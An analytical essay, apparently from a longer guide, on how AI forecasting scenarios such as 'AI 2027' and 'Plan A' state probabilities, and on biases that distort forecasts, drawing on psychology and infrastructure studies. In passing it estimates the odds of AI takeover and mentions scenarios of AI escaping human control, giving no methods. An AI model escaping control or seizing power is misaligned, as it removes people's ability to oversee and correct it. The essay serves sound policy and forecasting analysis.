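The definitions may explain part of the gap. "Plan A or something like it" covers more than Plan A, a takeover may not count as a total catastrophe, and Lifland's figures cover attempts that go badly. The authors may also have changed their minds. Lawfare's introduction to its interview, recorded a week after the first one, says Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. It doesn't give the new number, but Kokotajlo said he was encouraged by a petition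 in which 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the government to be able to slow AI development. Readers can't tell whether the odds rose or fell without dated estimates that use the same definition.

Readers also confuse the percentages. Hamamoto's first version of the guide gave 42 per cent as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success. According to a later correction, the figure was Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if America attempts the plan. The scenario's introduction should give the main figures in full sentences that include the assumptions behind each.

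The plan should be judged by the difference it makes, as with the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, so a low joint chance isn't a reason to reject it. By Lifland's medians, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points compared with Plan D. The authors differ greatly on the size of the gain. Kokotajlo gives Plan D only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover, so for him the gain is at least 60 points. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, gives Plan D a 55 per cent chance, so for him the gain is at most 26 points. They agree on the recommendation, but Greenblatt should be much less willing than Kokotajlo to make large sacrifices for it.

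### Would the deal hold?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries about the chips that the world would keep building under Plan A while regulators kept most of them away from the research that would speed up AI. He calls this "dry tinder" because if regulation broke down, companies could quickly use a decade's worth of new chips in a race. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a danger and says companies might race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before the deal.

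The authors' main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which works only if each government would act quickly in a crisis. A government that planned to break the deal could choose its moment and prepare to defend its sites. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) suggests the more direct solution of writing a version that mainly limits chips instead of algorithms. He says this would be easier to enforce.

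Limiting only chips, however, strengthens a different objection. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum post argued that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controls on giant data centres would be nearly useless. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, which is almost the opposite of the plan's openness. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and rely on bigger training runs instead, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Plan A therefore reduces the risk from algorithms by accepting more of Davidson's dry tinder.

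One author replied that limits on sharing would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, though he was open to them if there were political will. Another participant asked what would happen next under the commenter's plan. If Chinese and American officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. The commenter admitted that this would still be very bad news and hoped mainly to gain time.

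The team is also unsure about hidden projects, and Larsen reports that its members had different intuitions about them while writing. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion (the rapid acceleration that follows once AI does the research) by a factor of six, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would otherwise take one year would then take about six. At the low end, it would take three and a half, leaving inspectors much less time to find a hidden project.

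A slow collapse may be a bigger threat to the deal than cheating. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, thinks the greatest risk is going so slowly that the deal falls apart, and points out that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. Replying to a reader online, a team member put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent. This makes the team's case against Plan S, an indefinite halt, less clear-cut. They reject Plan S largely because they expect it to collapse within a decade or so, yet by their colleague's estimate their own deal has only even odds of lasting about that long. Their stronger argument is that Plan A would produce more safety research before a collapse, because researchers would have better AIs to study.

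### The politics

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post praised its detail but doubted that politicians would, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence inseparable from relations with China. The reader argued that most candidates see AI and China as unrelated issues. The reader also asked why no government in the story takes over the AI companies. The Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations offer precedents, many voters dislike the companies, and the simplest proposal may win in an election where candidates compete to sound tough.

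Plan B includes a form of nationalisation, in which the main American laboratories merge into one project that the president ultimately controls. But it combines this with sabotage of China, so readers never see what would happen if a government took over the companies and then negotiated. The omission matters because public ownership could make a deal easier by removing shareholders who want to race, but it could also make a deal more dangerous by giving one president control of the technology. Larsen's list of scenarios he wants someone to write includes a related idea, an international project modelled on the CERN physics laboratory. He also says the team is especially uncertain about the American governance part of the story.

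Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens until America reaches a deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. In August 2026 the team published tentative proposals for this, including a temporary pause and a minimum share of computing power for serving customers. Ngo had suggested something similar. The team had spent a year asking what happens next, yet Kokotajlo soon doubted the order of two large steps. This is a good reason to have outsiders ask some of those questions.

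In a commentary that Hamamoto summarises, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario has an economy growing by 50 per cent in one year, as it does in the story's 2032. The authors say they are uncertain about the figures but confident that AI will transform the economy. Slower growth would shrink the dividend that supports people after they lose their jobs, which might reduce public support for the deal, but it wouldn't undermine the case for verification.

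The plan also needs testing in a world where AI progress is slow. Alexander wrote that if only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations" are coming in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and none of this really matters. A reader on Astral Codex Ten asked what the plan's downsides would be in that case, and noted that people who see AI as a normal technology recommend quite different preparations. The downsides would matter to anyone who had paid for the inspections or gone without useful products during a pause. The plan may well be worth adopting as insurance, but a scenario in which superintelligence is a year away when the deal begins can't show how large those downsides would be.

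### What a written-out success proves

A detailed success story shows that its writers got from the present to a good outcome without noticing a contradiction. This is a useful test because many plans would fail it. For example, the *AI 2027* team's attempt to write a good ending in which alignment is harder failed it.

The AI Futures Project compares such a story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably demand a blueprint, but wouldn't award the contract just because a firm supplied one. Officials choosing a policy also need to see the rival plans worked out, and Larsen says that nobody has publicly done this in nearly as much depth for any of them. The team included short versions of Plans B, C, D and S, but one co-author admitted in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion that he had given these less detail and ended them without a definite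 outcome. He also said that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

The claim that Plan A beats Plans B, C and D therefore rests mainly on Lifland's comparison. He is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other three. He may be right, but the main story can't confirm it, because it follows one successful attempt and he estimates that 28 per cent of attempts end in takeover. A fairer comparison would give every plan the same starting conditions, then have its supporters write a scenario in which it succeeds and its opponents write one in which it fails. The authors explain that this seldom happens because testing a rival's policy properly takes a lot of work and wins few arguments, while testing one's own may turn up problems that an advocate would rather not publish.

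## Stating how likely the story is

A plan that works in a carefully tested story may still be unlikely to work in reality. Authors usually have some idea of how likely their scenario is, but they can't convey it with a single number. The story is usually much less likely than the outcome it leads to, and the most likely year for an event can be well before the median year. Readers who have to guess these figures from the story will probably get them wrong, because experiments show that vivid or well-explained events seem more probable than they are.

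### The story and its outcome

Suppose a scenario describes how the United States government comes to take over a leading AI company by the end of 2032. The story has ten steps. Spies steal a model, criminals get hold of a copy and shut down part of the power grid, Congress holds hearings, and so on until the president signs the order. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

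0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent

Every step is likely, yet the odds are about eight to one against the story.

The government could also take over the company for other reasons. The company might go bankrupt and need a rescue, or a candidate might win the presidency by promising a takeover. Suppose that whenever events depart from the story, the takeover still happens one time in five. Its total chance is then:

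P(outcome) = P(story) + P(not the story) × P(outcome | not the story)

= 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.2 ≈ 0.29

The takeover is nearly three times as likely as the story, which describes only one way it could happen. Readers overlook the other ways if they dismiss the takeover because the blackout seems far-fetched, or if they believe the story because they expect some kind of takeover.

Critics sometimes underestimate how likely a story is because they multiply the chance of each step on its own, rather than its chance given the earlier steps. A blackout caused by a stolen model may seem very unlikely on its own, but it's much more likely once criminals have the model. If each of the ten steps seems to have a 50 per cent chance on its own, a critic who multiplies those chances will put the story at 0.1 per cent. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the correct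 figure is 11 per cent.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the team tried to pick what it thought most likely on the most important matters, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved governments would get. He added that strange events give critics more to criticize. They do, but a critic who shows that one such event is improbable has shown very little about the outcome.

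### The year in the title

Dates cause similar confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman coder these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

If no later year has more than 8 per cent, the modal year is 2027. The median is 2030, when the running total of the probabilities passes 50 per cent. The median is three years later than the mode because the event can't happen in the past but could happen at any time in the future, or never.

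A scenario named after 2027 would have a year in its title that the forecaster thinks has an 82 per cent chance of being wrong. A reader who took 2027 as the median would think a superhuman coder had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then, but the forecaster gives it 23 per cent. The forecaster also gives a 45 per cent chance that it will arrive after 2030 or never.

The forecast also changes as time passes. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the forecaster has to rule out the first two rows and divide the remaining chances by 0.77. The modal year is then 2028, at 18 per cent, and the median is later than 2030, because the chances through 2030 add up to only 42 per cent. A newspaper could report that the forecaster had pushed back their prediction, even though they have learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

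*AI 2027* kept its year even though Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that this was partly because changing the year would be annoying. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. This is understandable, but it changed the meaning of the year in the title from a median to a modal year.

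### Why detail is convincing

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often break this rule when one event seems to explain the other.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Students made a smaller error of the same kind, giving 2.2 per cent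 to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

The invasion makes the break in relations easier to believe because it supplies a reason. In another of the experiments, students ranked a suspect's murder of an employee as more likely when the description included the motive of keeping the employee from talking to the police. Scenario writers routinely add motives and causes, which often make a scene more believable but less likely.

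No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, and giving such reminders is one of the best reasons to write a scenario. But a story can't be more likely than its outcome, so a forecaster who gives 0.47 per cent to an invasion followed by a break in relations has to give at least as much to a break for any reason. The reminder should therefore raise the estimate for the break as well.

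People also make the error when both questions are in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group a higher figure. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent of students made the error. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, the rate fell to 11 per cent. They had designed the problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how often people go wrong in everyday life. Still, the size of the improvement is encouraging for anyone presenting a scenario's odds.

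Tversky and Kahneman also warned that stories make plans look too safe. A plan succeeds only if every step works, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the plan fails about 40 per cent of the time. A recommendation scenario shows the success in full, and its author can truthfully say that each failure was too unlikely to include.

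### Picturing an outcome

Even without added details, an event can seem more likely to people who have imagined it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference.

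*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, offers a reason. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume it's true and ask how well it fits what they know. They then look at the evidence from that point of view and pay less attention to viable alternatives.

Writing a scenario is a much longer version of the same task. A writer might spend a year working out how an AI escapes human control, assuming throughout that it does. Even an exploratory writer with no wish to persuade can therefore become overconfident in the scenario, and the AI Futures Project lists this among the dangers of its own method.

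AI Futures Project's record doesn't show clearly whether the imagination effect changed its forecasts. According to the group, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024, when work on *AI 2027* began, to 2031 when the scenario came out 15 months later. That shift fits the imagination effect, but Lifland attributes part of it to time spent around people who expected AGI sooner, and part to test scores and early versions of the timelines model. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's median moved a year in the other direction. A team could check for the effect by having every author write down their estimates before the first draft, then comparing any changes with those of colleagues who didn't work on the story.

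### Experts who considered more possibilities

An obvious remedy is to imagine several futures instead of one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters.

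Working through detailed scenarios made experts' probability estimates worse. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, recounts that Tetlock first asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into detailed combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. When the experts gave each combination its own probability, the average total was 1.58. For the foxes it was 2.09, more than twice the possible total.

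According to a post on Econlib, Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, in which experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen and foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed odd possibilities. This is uncomfortable for scenario writers, because the open-minded specialists they would most like to consult were the most easily swayed.

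Collins reports that even after the totals were forced back to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert gives Canada a 10 per cent chance of breaking up, then considers six ways it could happen and gives each 8 per cent, for a total of 48. The expert considers only two ways for the country to stay together and gives each 50 per cent, for an overall total of 148. Dividing each figure by 1.48 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of a break-up is now 32 per cent instead of 10, because the expert considered more ways for the country to break up than to stay together.

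An AI scenario set with four disasters and one good future could have the same effect on readers who judge each scenario separately. The remedy is to first estimate the probability of a broad outcome, such as disaster, and then divide it among the scenarios that end that way.

### When scenarios help

Tetlock later took part in an experiment whose results were more favorable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training before they forecast world events. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 1.

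Over the first year, people with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with none. Those with probability training, who learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. The gains were small. For people who worked alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with the scenario course and 0.40 with the probability course, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of AI a decade ahead. But they suggest that imagining more futures is safe when people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent.

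Most other studies with good results measured decisions instead of forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well over the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

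People who pay more attention to the worst futures may make better choices even if they also overestimate how likely those futures are. In 1993 Schoemaker proposed that scenarios work similarly, by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. This would explain how the same technique could improve decisions in one study and make probability estimates less accurate in another. It also means that an official who chooses a robust policy after reading a set of scenarios shouldn't trust their resulting sense of how likely each scenario is.

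Two further experiments favour scenarios. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied 252 graduate management students and found that the method made them less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. In a business simulation described in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players who imagined several futures found it easier to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

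The number of scenarios matters too. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops in which transport experts judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. Each expert first worked with one scenario, assigned at random within their profession. In one workshop, 71 per cent of judgements then changed, and the changes tended to follow the scenario. When an investment was useful in the assigned future, 63 per cent of the changes favoured it, compared with 47 per cent overall.

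After the experts had seen all the scenarios, their average confidence was still about 81 per cent, although most individual judgements had changed. In another workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent. There was no control group, so a day of discussion alone might have done some of this. Phadnis and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on confidence had conflicting results. Schoemaker's business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates in a 1996 study became more sure. An official who reads one AI story should still expect it to pull their judgement towards policies that suit it.

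### Do labels correct the effect?

Authors often try to prevent misreadings with a label such as "not a prediction". The Citrini essay opened with one, and the market fell anyway. Investors may still have understood the label, because it can be sensible to sell after learning of a neglected risk, even a small one.

*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes the closest experimental evidence, a 1982 study by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Participants looked at data on firefighters' attitudes to risk and their success at work, and wrote an explanation of why the two might be related. Even after Anderson told them that the data were fictional, they still believed in the relationship more strongly than people who hadn't written an explanation. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

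Anderson's participants kept their belief even after learning that their evidence was worthless, which is a bad sign for disclaimers. "Not a prediction" is a much weaker message, since readers can't tell from it whether the authors think the story has a 1 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, or refuse to guess. But Anderson's participants got the news after they had formed a belief, and a preface may work better because it comes before the story.

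Anderson also had some people describe both possible relationships before they saw any data, and this worked as well as the second explanation did afterwards. A scenario could copy this by opening with a short account of how events might turn out differently. Later experiments that Litchfield and Fan review suggest that any plausible alternative will help, even if it isn't the exact opposite. In their own experiments, on employee theft at a burger chain, people who produced several explanations were more willing to wait and gather information, but having several good explanations could also make them feel they already knew enough.

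Clear labels can fail in the press as well. AI Futures Project published an interactive model of AI progress that by default displayed dates based on Lifland's estimates, with an explanation of this at the top left of the page. Four newspapers still implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. The group then changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates, which will probably help more than a larger label because readers who skip the explanation will now see the date they were looking for.

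None of these experiments used an AI scenario or tested the words "not a prediction". Researchers could run a direct test cheaply by giving randomly chosen groups of readers the same AI story with no label, with "not a prediction", with a numerical probability, or with a short alternative story. They could ask all the readers how likely the story and its outcome are, then ask again a month later, when many will have forgotten the preface. Without such results, authors shouldn't assume that a disclaimer changes how likely readers think the story is.

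### Putting the figures on the page

Giving a numerical likelihood at least tells readers how likely the authors think the story is. For the takeover story, the authors could give likelihoods as counts out of 100 possible futures, since people make fewer conjunction errors with counts than with percentages. The first and third figures below come from the earlier calculation, and the others are invented.

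| What the figure covers | Number of futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The outcome: the government takes over a leading AI company by the end of 2032 | 29 |
| Something like the story: it does so within two years of serious damage by a stolen model | 18 |
| The storyline: all ten main steps happen | 11 |
| First branch: all ten steps happen, and the government shares the model with allies | 6 |
| Second branch: all ten steps happen, and the government keeps the model secret | 4 |

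Each of the first three groups contains the next, so an author who gives a group a higher estimate than the one containing it has committed the conjunction fallacy. The two branches add up to 10 instead of 11, which leaves one future for endings the scenario doesn't describe.

Authors should estimate the probability of the outcome before they start drafting, and state it first. They can also ask someone who hasn't read the story for a second opinion. The estimate needs a deadline, or a set of dates. The forecaster in the earlier example could write, "We give this a 23 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 55 per cent chance by the end of 2030." A title without a year would avoid the problem.

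Anyone giving a probability for the storyline has to say which steps it covers. The 11 per cent figure covers ten main steps. If it also covered every name, date and conversation, it would be practically zero and of no use to readers.

The probability of "something like this" is often the most useful figure, because most readers want to know whether to prepare for this kind of future, and few care whether each scene comes true. It's also the easiest figure to leave vague. *Plan A* gave 5 to 20 per cent to its plan "or something like it", but readers couldn't tell how similar a deal had to be to count. The row in the table names the features that have to match (a stolen model, serious damage, and a takeover within two years) so that anyone can later check whether they did.

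Each branch needs two figures, its probability once events reach the branch point and its probability from today, because readers can easily confuse them. If events reach the branch point, the government shares the model about 55 per cent of the time (6 out of 11), but the chance of that ending from today is only 6 per cent. The 55 per cent figure belongs at the branch point, where readers wonder what happens next, and the 6 per cent figure belongs at the front with the others.

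Some authors will prefer words to numbers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post suggested using likelihood terms consistently, as intelligence analysts try to do. This would improve on "plausible", which one reader may take to mean 5 per cent and another 50, but only if the authors also print the range of probabilities each word stands for.

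## Keeping the wish to persuade out of the forecast

Authors who give a probability for every part of a scenario can still mislead readers if their wish to persuade has influenced the numbers. AI scenarios are too new and too few to show how often this happens. But published forecasts in transport, finance and public pensions go back decades, and researchers have compared thousands of them with what happened.

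### How persuasion gets in

Suppose an author who wants governments to license powerful AI models writes a scenario in which criminals use one to attack hospitals. The author may honestly estimate the chance of such attacks at 10 per cent and choose to write about them because they make the best case for licensing. Even if every sentence of the story is fair, readers who see only this future will probably think it more likely than the author does.

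The story also depends on inputs that nobody knows well, such as how long criminals would take to copy a leading model. If the evidence allows anything from six months to three years, an author who hopes to alarm readers may find the arguments for nine months slightly more convincing. Each judgement looks reasonable, but the errors compound. If a forecast multiplies eight inputs and the author overestimates each by 10 per cent, the result is about 2.1 times what it should be (1.1⁸).

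The wish to persuade can also make a forecast too mild. An author who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent may write 15, because officials would stop reading at 40. This is harder to catch than exaggeration, since readers tend to assume a moderate number was chosen carefully. Critics therefore can't assume that an advocate's private estimate is less extreme than the published one.

After publishing a scenario, an advocate may accept a frightening test result the same day but spend a month looking for flaws in a reassuring one. Both responses can involve honest work, but holding unwelcome results to a higher standard biases the forecast, because the advocate takes longer to make revisions based on those results.

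Editors and readers also add bias when they decide which scenarios become famous. Suppose a hundred analysts estimate when AI will automate coding, and their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. If newspapers cover only the five earliest dates, the forecasts the public hears about will be too early on average, even though no analyst skewed an estimate. Analysts who notice which dates get coverage then have a reason to make their own forecasts earlier.

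### Transport forecasts

Transport planners forecast a project's cost and ridership, and anyone can check the forecasts soon after it opens. Martin Wachs, who chaired the urban planning department at the University of California at Los Angeles, described the awkward position of these forecasters. Under the law and in the public's view, their analysis should help officials choose, but their bosses and clients often expect it to support a choice already made for political reasons. Forecasts overestimated ridership for 33 of the 35 American transit projects he studied and underestimated the cost of 28.

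TR News, a transport research magazine, quotes his finding that planners and consultants often "cooked" forecasts to produce numbers "dramatic enough to gain federal support". In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) describe one of his interviews, in which a planner admitted repeatedly lowering a project's costs and raising its passenger numbers to satisfy a local politician. They add that the researcher considered most of his own evidence circumstantial.

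Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl then looked for the same pattern in 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of them. The average overrun was 28 per cent across all the projects, 45 per cent for rail and 20 per cent for roads. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and that honest optimists should learn from experience, yet overruns were about as large as they had been 70 years earlier. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they didn't claim final proof.

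Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a gap in this argument, which an invented example can illustrate. Ten projects would each cost $100 million, and honest planners estimate two of them at $80 million, two at $90 million, two at $100 million, two at $110 million and two at $120 million. The estimates are right on average. But a government that builds the four projects with the lowest estimates expects to pay an average of $85 million for each and pays $100 million, an overrun of about 18 per cent. Experience won't remove the overruns as long as governments keep choosing projects with low estimates.

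To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added unbiased random errors and had a computer pick the 100 projects that looked best. The chosen projects cost more and delivered less than estimated, and the gap grew when the computer rejected more proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception also happens, but average errors can't prove it.

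Both deception and selection could explain why transit forecasts overestimate more than road forecasts. Steins (2005), in *The 'Dark Side' Of Transit Forecasting*, summarises a comparison by Flyvbjerg's team of forecast and actual traffic on 210 projects. About half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, but the errors did not lean strongly in either direction. Transit ridership forecasts were, on average, more than double the real figure. American transit projects compete for a limited pot of federal money, while states receive most of their highway money by formula. Transit promoters therefore have more to gain from exaggerating, so deception would produce this pattern. But selection would too, because it is also stronger where forecasts help decide who gets the money.

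Studying more projects hasn't settled whether planners mislead on purpose. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) examined 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. On average, rail projects cost 40 per cent more and carried 34 per cent fewer passengers than planned. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledged that selection might explain part of this, and they attributed the rest to planners' optimism or deliberate misrepresentation, without choosing between them. In 2002, with an eighth as many projects, Flyvbjerg had been more definite that planners lied.

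Better evidence comes from a change in incentives. The American government at first compared transit projects by their forecast ridership relative to cost. It later gave these forecasts less weight, and *Scaling the Summit* (Voulgaris, 2019) reports that this inadvertently made them more accurate. Voulgaris (2017) traces a longer shift in what people thought the forecasts were for, from promoting projects to judging them fairly and later to helping local agencies decide. Bias fell over that time.

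Other things changed at the same time, so this wasn't a clean experiment. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* notes that applicants had to start using a standard software package and that forecasters later came under more pressure to show the public their inputs. Projects also became more modest, which partly explains the better cost estimates. Still, forecasters had exaggerated ridership to gain an edge over competing projects, so it makes sense that they did this less when the advantage shrank.

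In interviews with 29 travel forecasters in the United States and Canada, the ones most likely to introduce bias assumed that their work had little or no effect on policy. Other forecasters kept cost estimates low for the public's sake, hoping that contractors would then spend less. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a false estimate can lead a government to build the wrong project. A scenario writer who expects an AI development in four years but says one, so that officials will finally act, could do similar harm. Officials who think they have one year will choose emergency measures, even if a slower measure would have worked better over four.

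### Stock analysts and pension actuaries

Stock analysts face a similar conflict when their bank earns fees from the companies they rate. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Shares did worse after a "buy" recommendation from the bank that had managed the offering than after one from an unaffiliated firm. Selection could also explain this, since companies tend to hire the bank whose analysts already think most highly of them. But in 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged internet stocks they were recommending to customers. A gap between what forecasters say in private and in public is much stronger evidence of deliberate bias than any average error.

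The American Social Security system, which pays pensions to retired and disabled workers, shows how forecasts can go wrong when forecasters try hard to resist pressure. Its actuaries have made forecasts since 1942, but Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) published the first systematic check of them, in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*. They found little bias in the financial forecasts until about 2000. After that, nearly all the errors made the pension funds look healthier than they were.

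The forecasts were wrong partly because people lived longer than the actuaries expected. The 2005 report predicted that a 65-year-old man in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, but the true figure was 17.9, which added about 151,000 men to the pension rolls. The recession that began in late 2007 explains some of the later errors, but the actuaries had already been underestimating lifespans for years.

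The companion paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), reports that the actuaries' five-year-ahead forecasts overestimated the programme's cost by an average of 0.10 percentage points of taxable wages in 1978–1999 and underestimated it by 1.38 points from 2000. By then, politicians were fighting over whether to cut the system back or move part of it into private accounts. Kashin and colleagues think the actuaries resisted political pressure so firmly that they also resisted real evidence about lifespans.

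People involved in the process said that the office valued consistency over accuracy. When outside advisers pushed hard for a change to one assumption, the chief actuary sometimes made part of the change and then offset it by adjusting an unrelated assumption, so the final forecast stayed much the same.

Kashin and colleagues saw no need to assume bad intentions. They may have been too generous, because for 15 years the office assumed slower gains in lifespan than its advisers recommended, which would also have suited anyone who wanted to protect the system from cuts. But the interviewees, who had been promised anonymity and so had little reason to be polite, often described the chief actuary as "intellectually biased, but not politically biased". AI forecasters could easily fall into the same habit. A team that critics call alarmist one month and complacent the next may keep its numbers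 steady to prove its independence, and so miss a real change.

### Which came first, the forecast or the policy?

A writer who expects AI to escape human control by 2030 has a good reason to support a slowdown. If another writer wants a slowdown for a different reason, such as protecting jobs, that preference gives them a motive to expect AI to escape. Both could publish the same scenario and recommendation, but only the second writer's policy preference is a reason to distrust the forecast.

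| Evidence | Suggests that the forecast came first | Suggests that the policy came first |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts | The author published similar dates before supporting the policy | The dates changed after the author joined the campaign |
| Bets | The author offers odds close to the published probability | The author accepts only much safer odds |
| Revisions | Some announced changes weaken the case for the policy | Every change strengthens it |
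| Rejected drafts | The policy changed when the forecast did | The inputs changed until the story supported the policy |

By these tests, Kokotajlo's forecast seems to have come before his policy. In December 2022, more than three years before *Plan A* recommended a deal with China, his median forecast for AGI was already 2027. In 2025 he announced later dates, which made a deal look less urgent. But he may already have wanted governments to slow AI down in 2022, so these dates show only that the forecast came before that particular plan.

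Accepting a bet on a forecast is evidence that an author believes it. An author who gives a superhuman coder a 30 per cent chance of arriving by a deadline should be glad to risk $30 to win $80, because a $70 prize would be enough to break even on average. Refusing proves little, since many people dislike gambling, and an author who predicts a catastrophe might not survive to collect. In that case, the sceptic can pay first, and the author repays a larger sum if the catastrophe hasn't happened by the deadline.

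Rejected drafts would probably be the best evidence of whether a wish to persuade shaped a forecast, but authors seldom publish them. Anyone who had seen every version of the forecast by Wachs's planner would have known that he kept adjusting it to make a case. If the *AI 2027* team released its scrapped first draft with a note on the main changes, readers could see whether the story had become more alarming and why.

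Readers can also ask authors what result would make them drop the policy. An author who would support the same slowdown whether AGI was due in 2028 or 2045 may have excellent reasons, but those reasons don't depend on the date, so the scenario shouldn't be built around it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an unbiased forecast can change what people do. Suppose a team warns of a 60 per cent chance that spies will steal a leading AI model by the end of 2028. The warning alarms companies into improving their security, which prevents the theft and makes the forecast look wrong.

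A scenario about an AI race can help cause one. Suppose an American official will hold back only if China seems at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. The official first puts the chance at 65 per cent, but lowers it to 55 after reading a gripping scenario in which both countries race, and approves a crash programme. Chinese officials learn of it and start their own. The two countries are now racing, as the scenario described, though they might not have been if nobody had read it.

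In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add, "We emphatically are not doing this". They also hope that the events they describe won't happen. This is good evidence of their intentions, but a story can encourage an AI race even if its authors don't want one.

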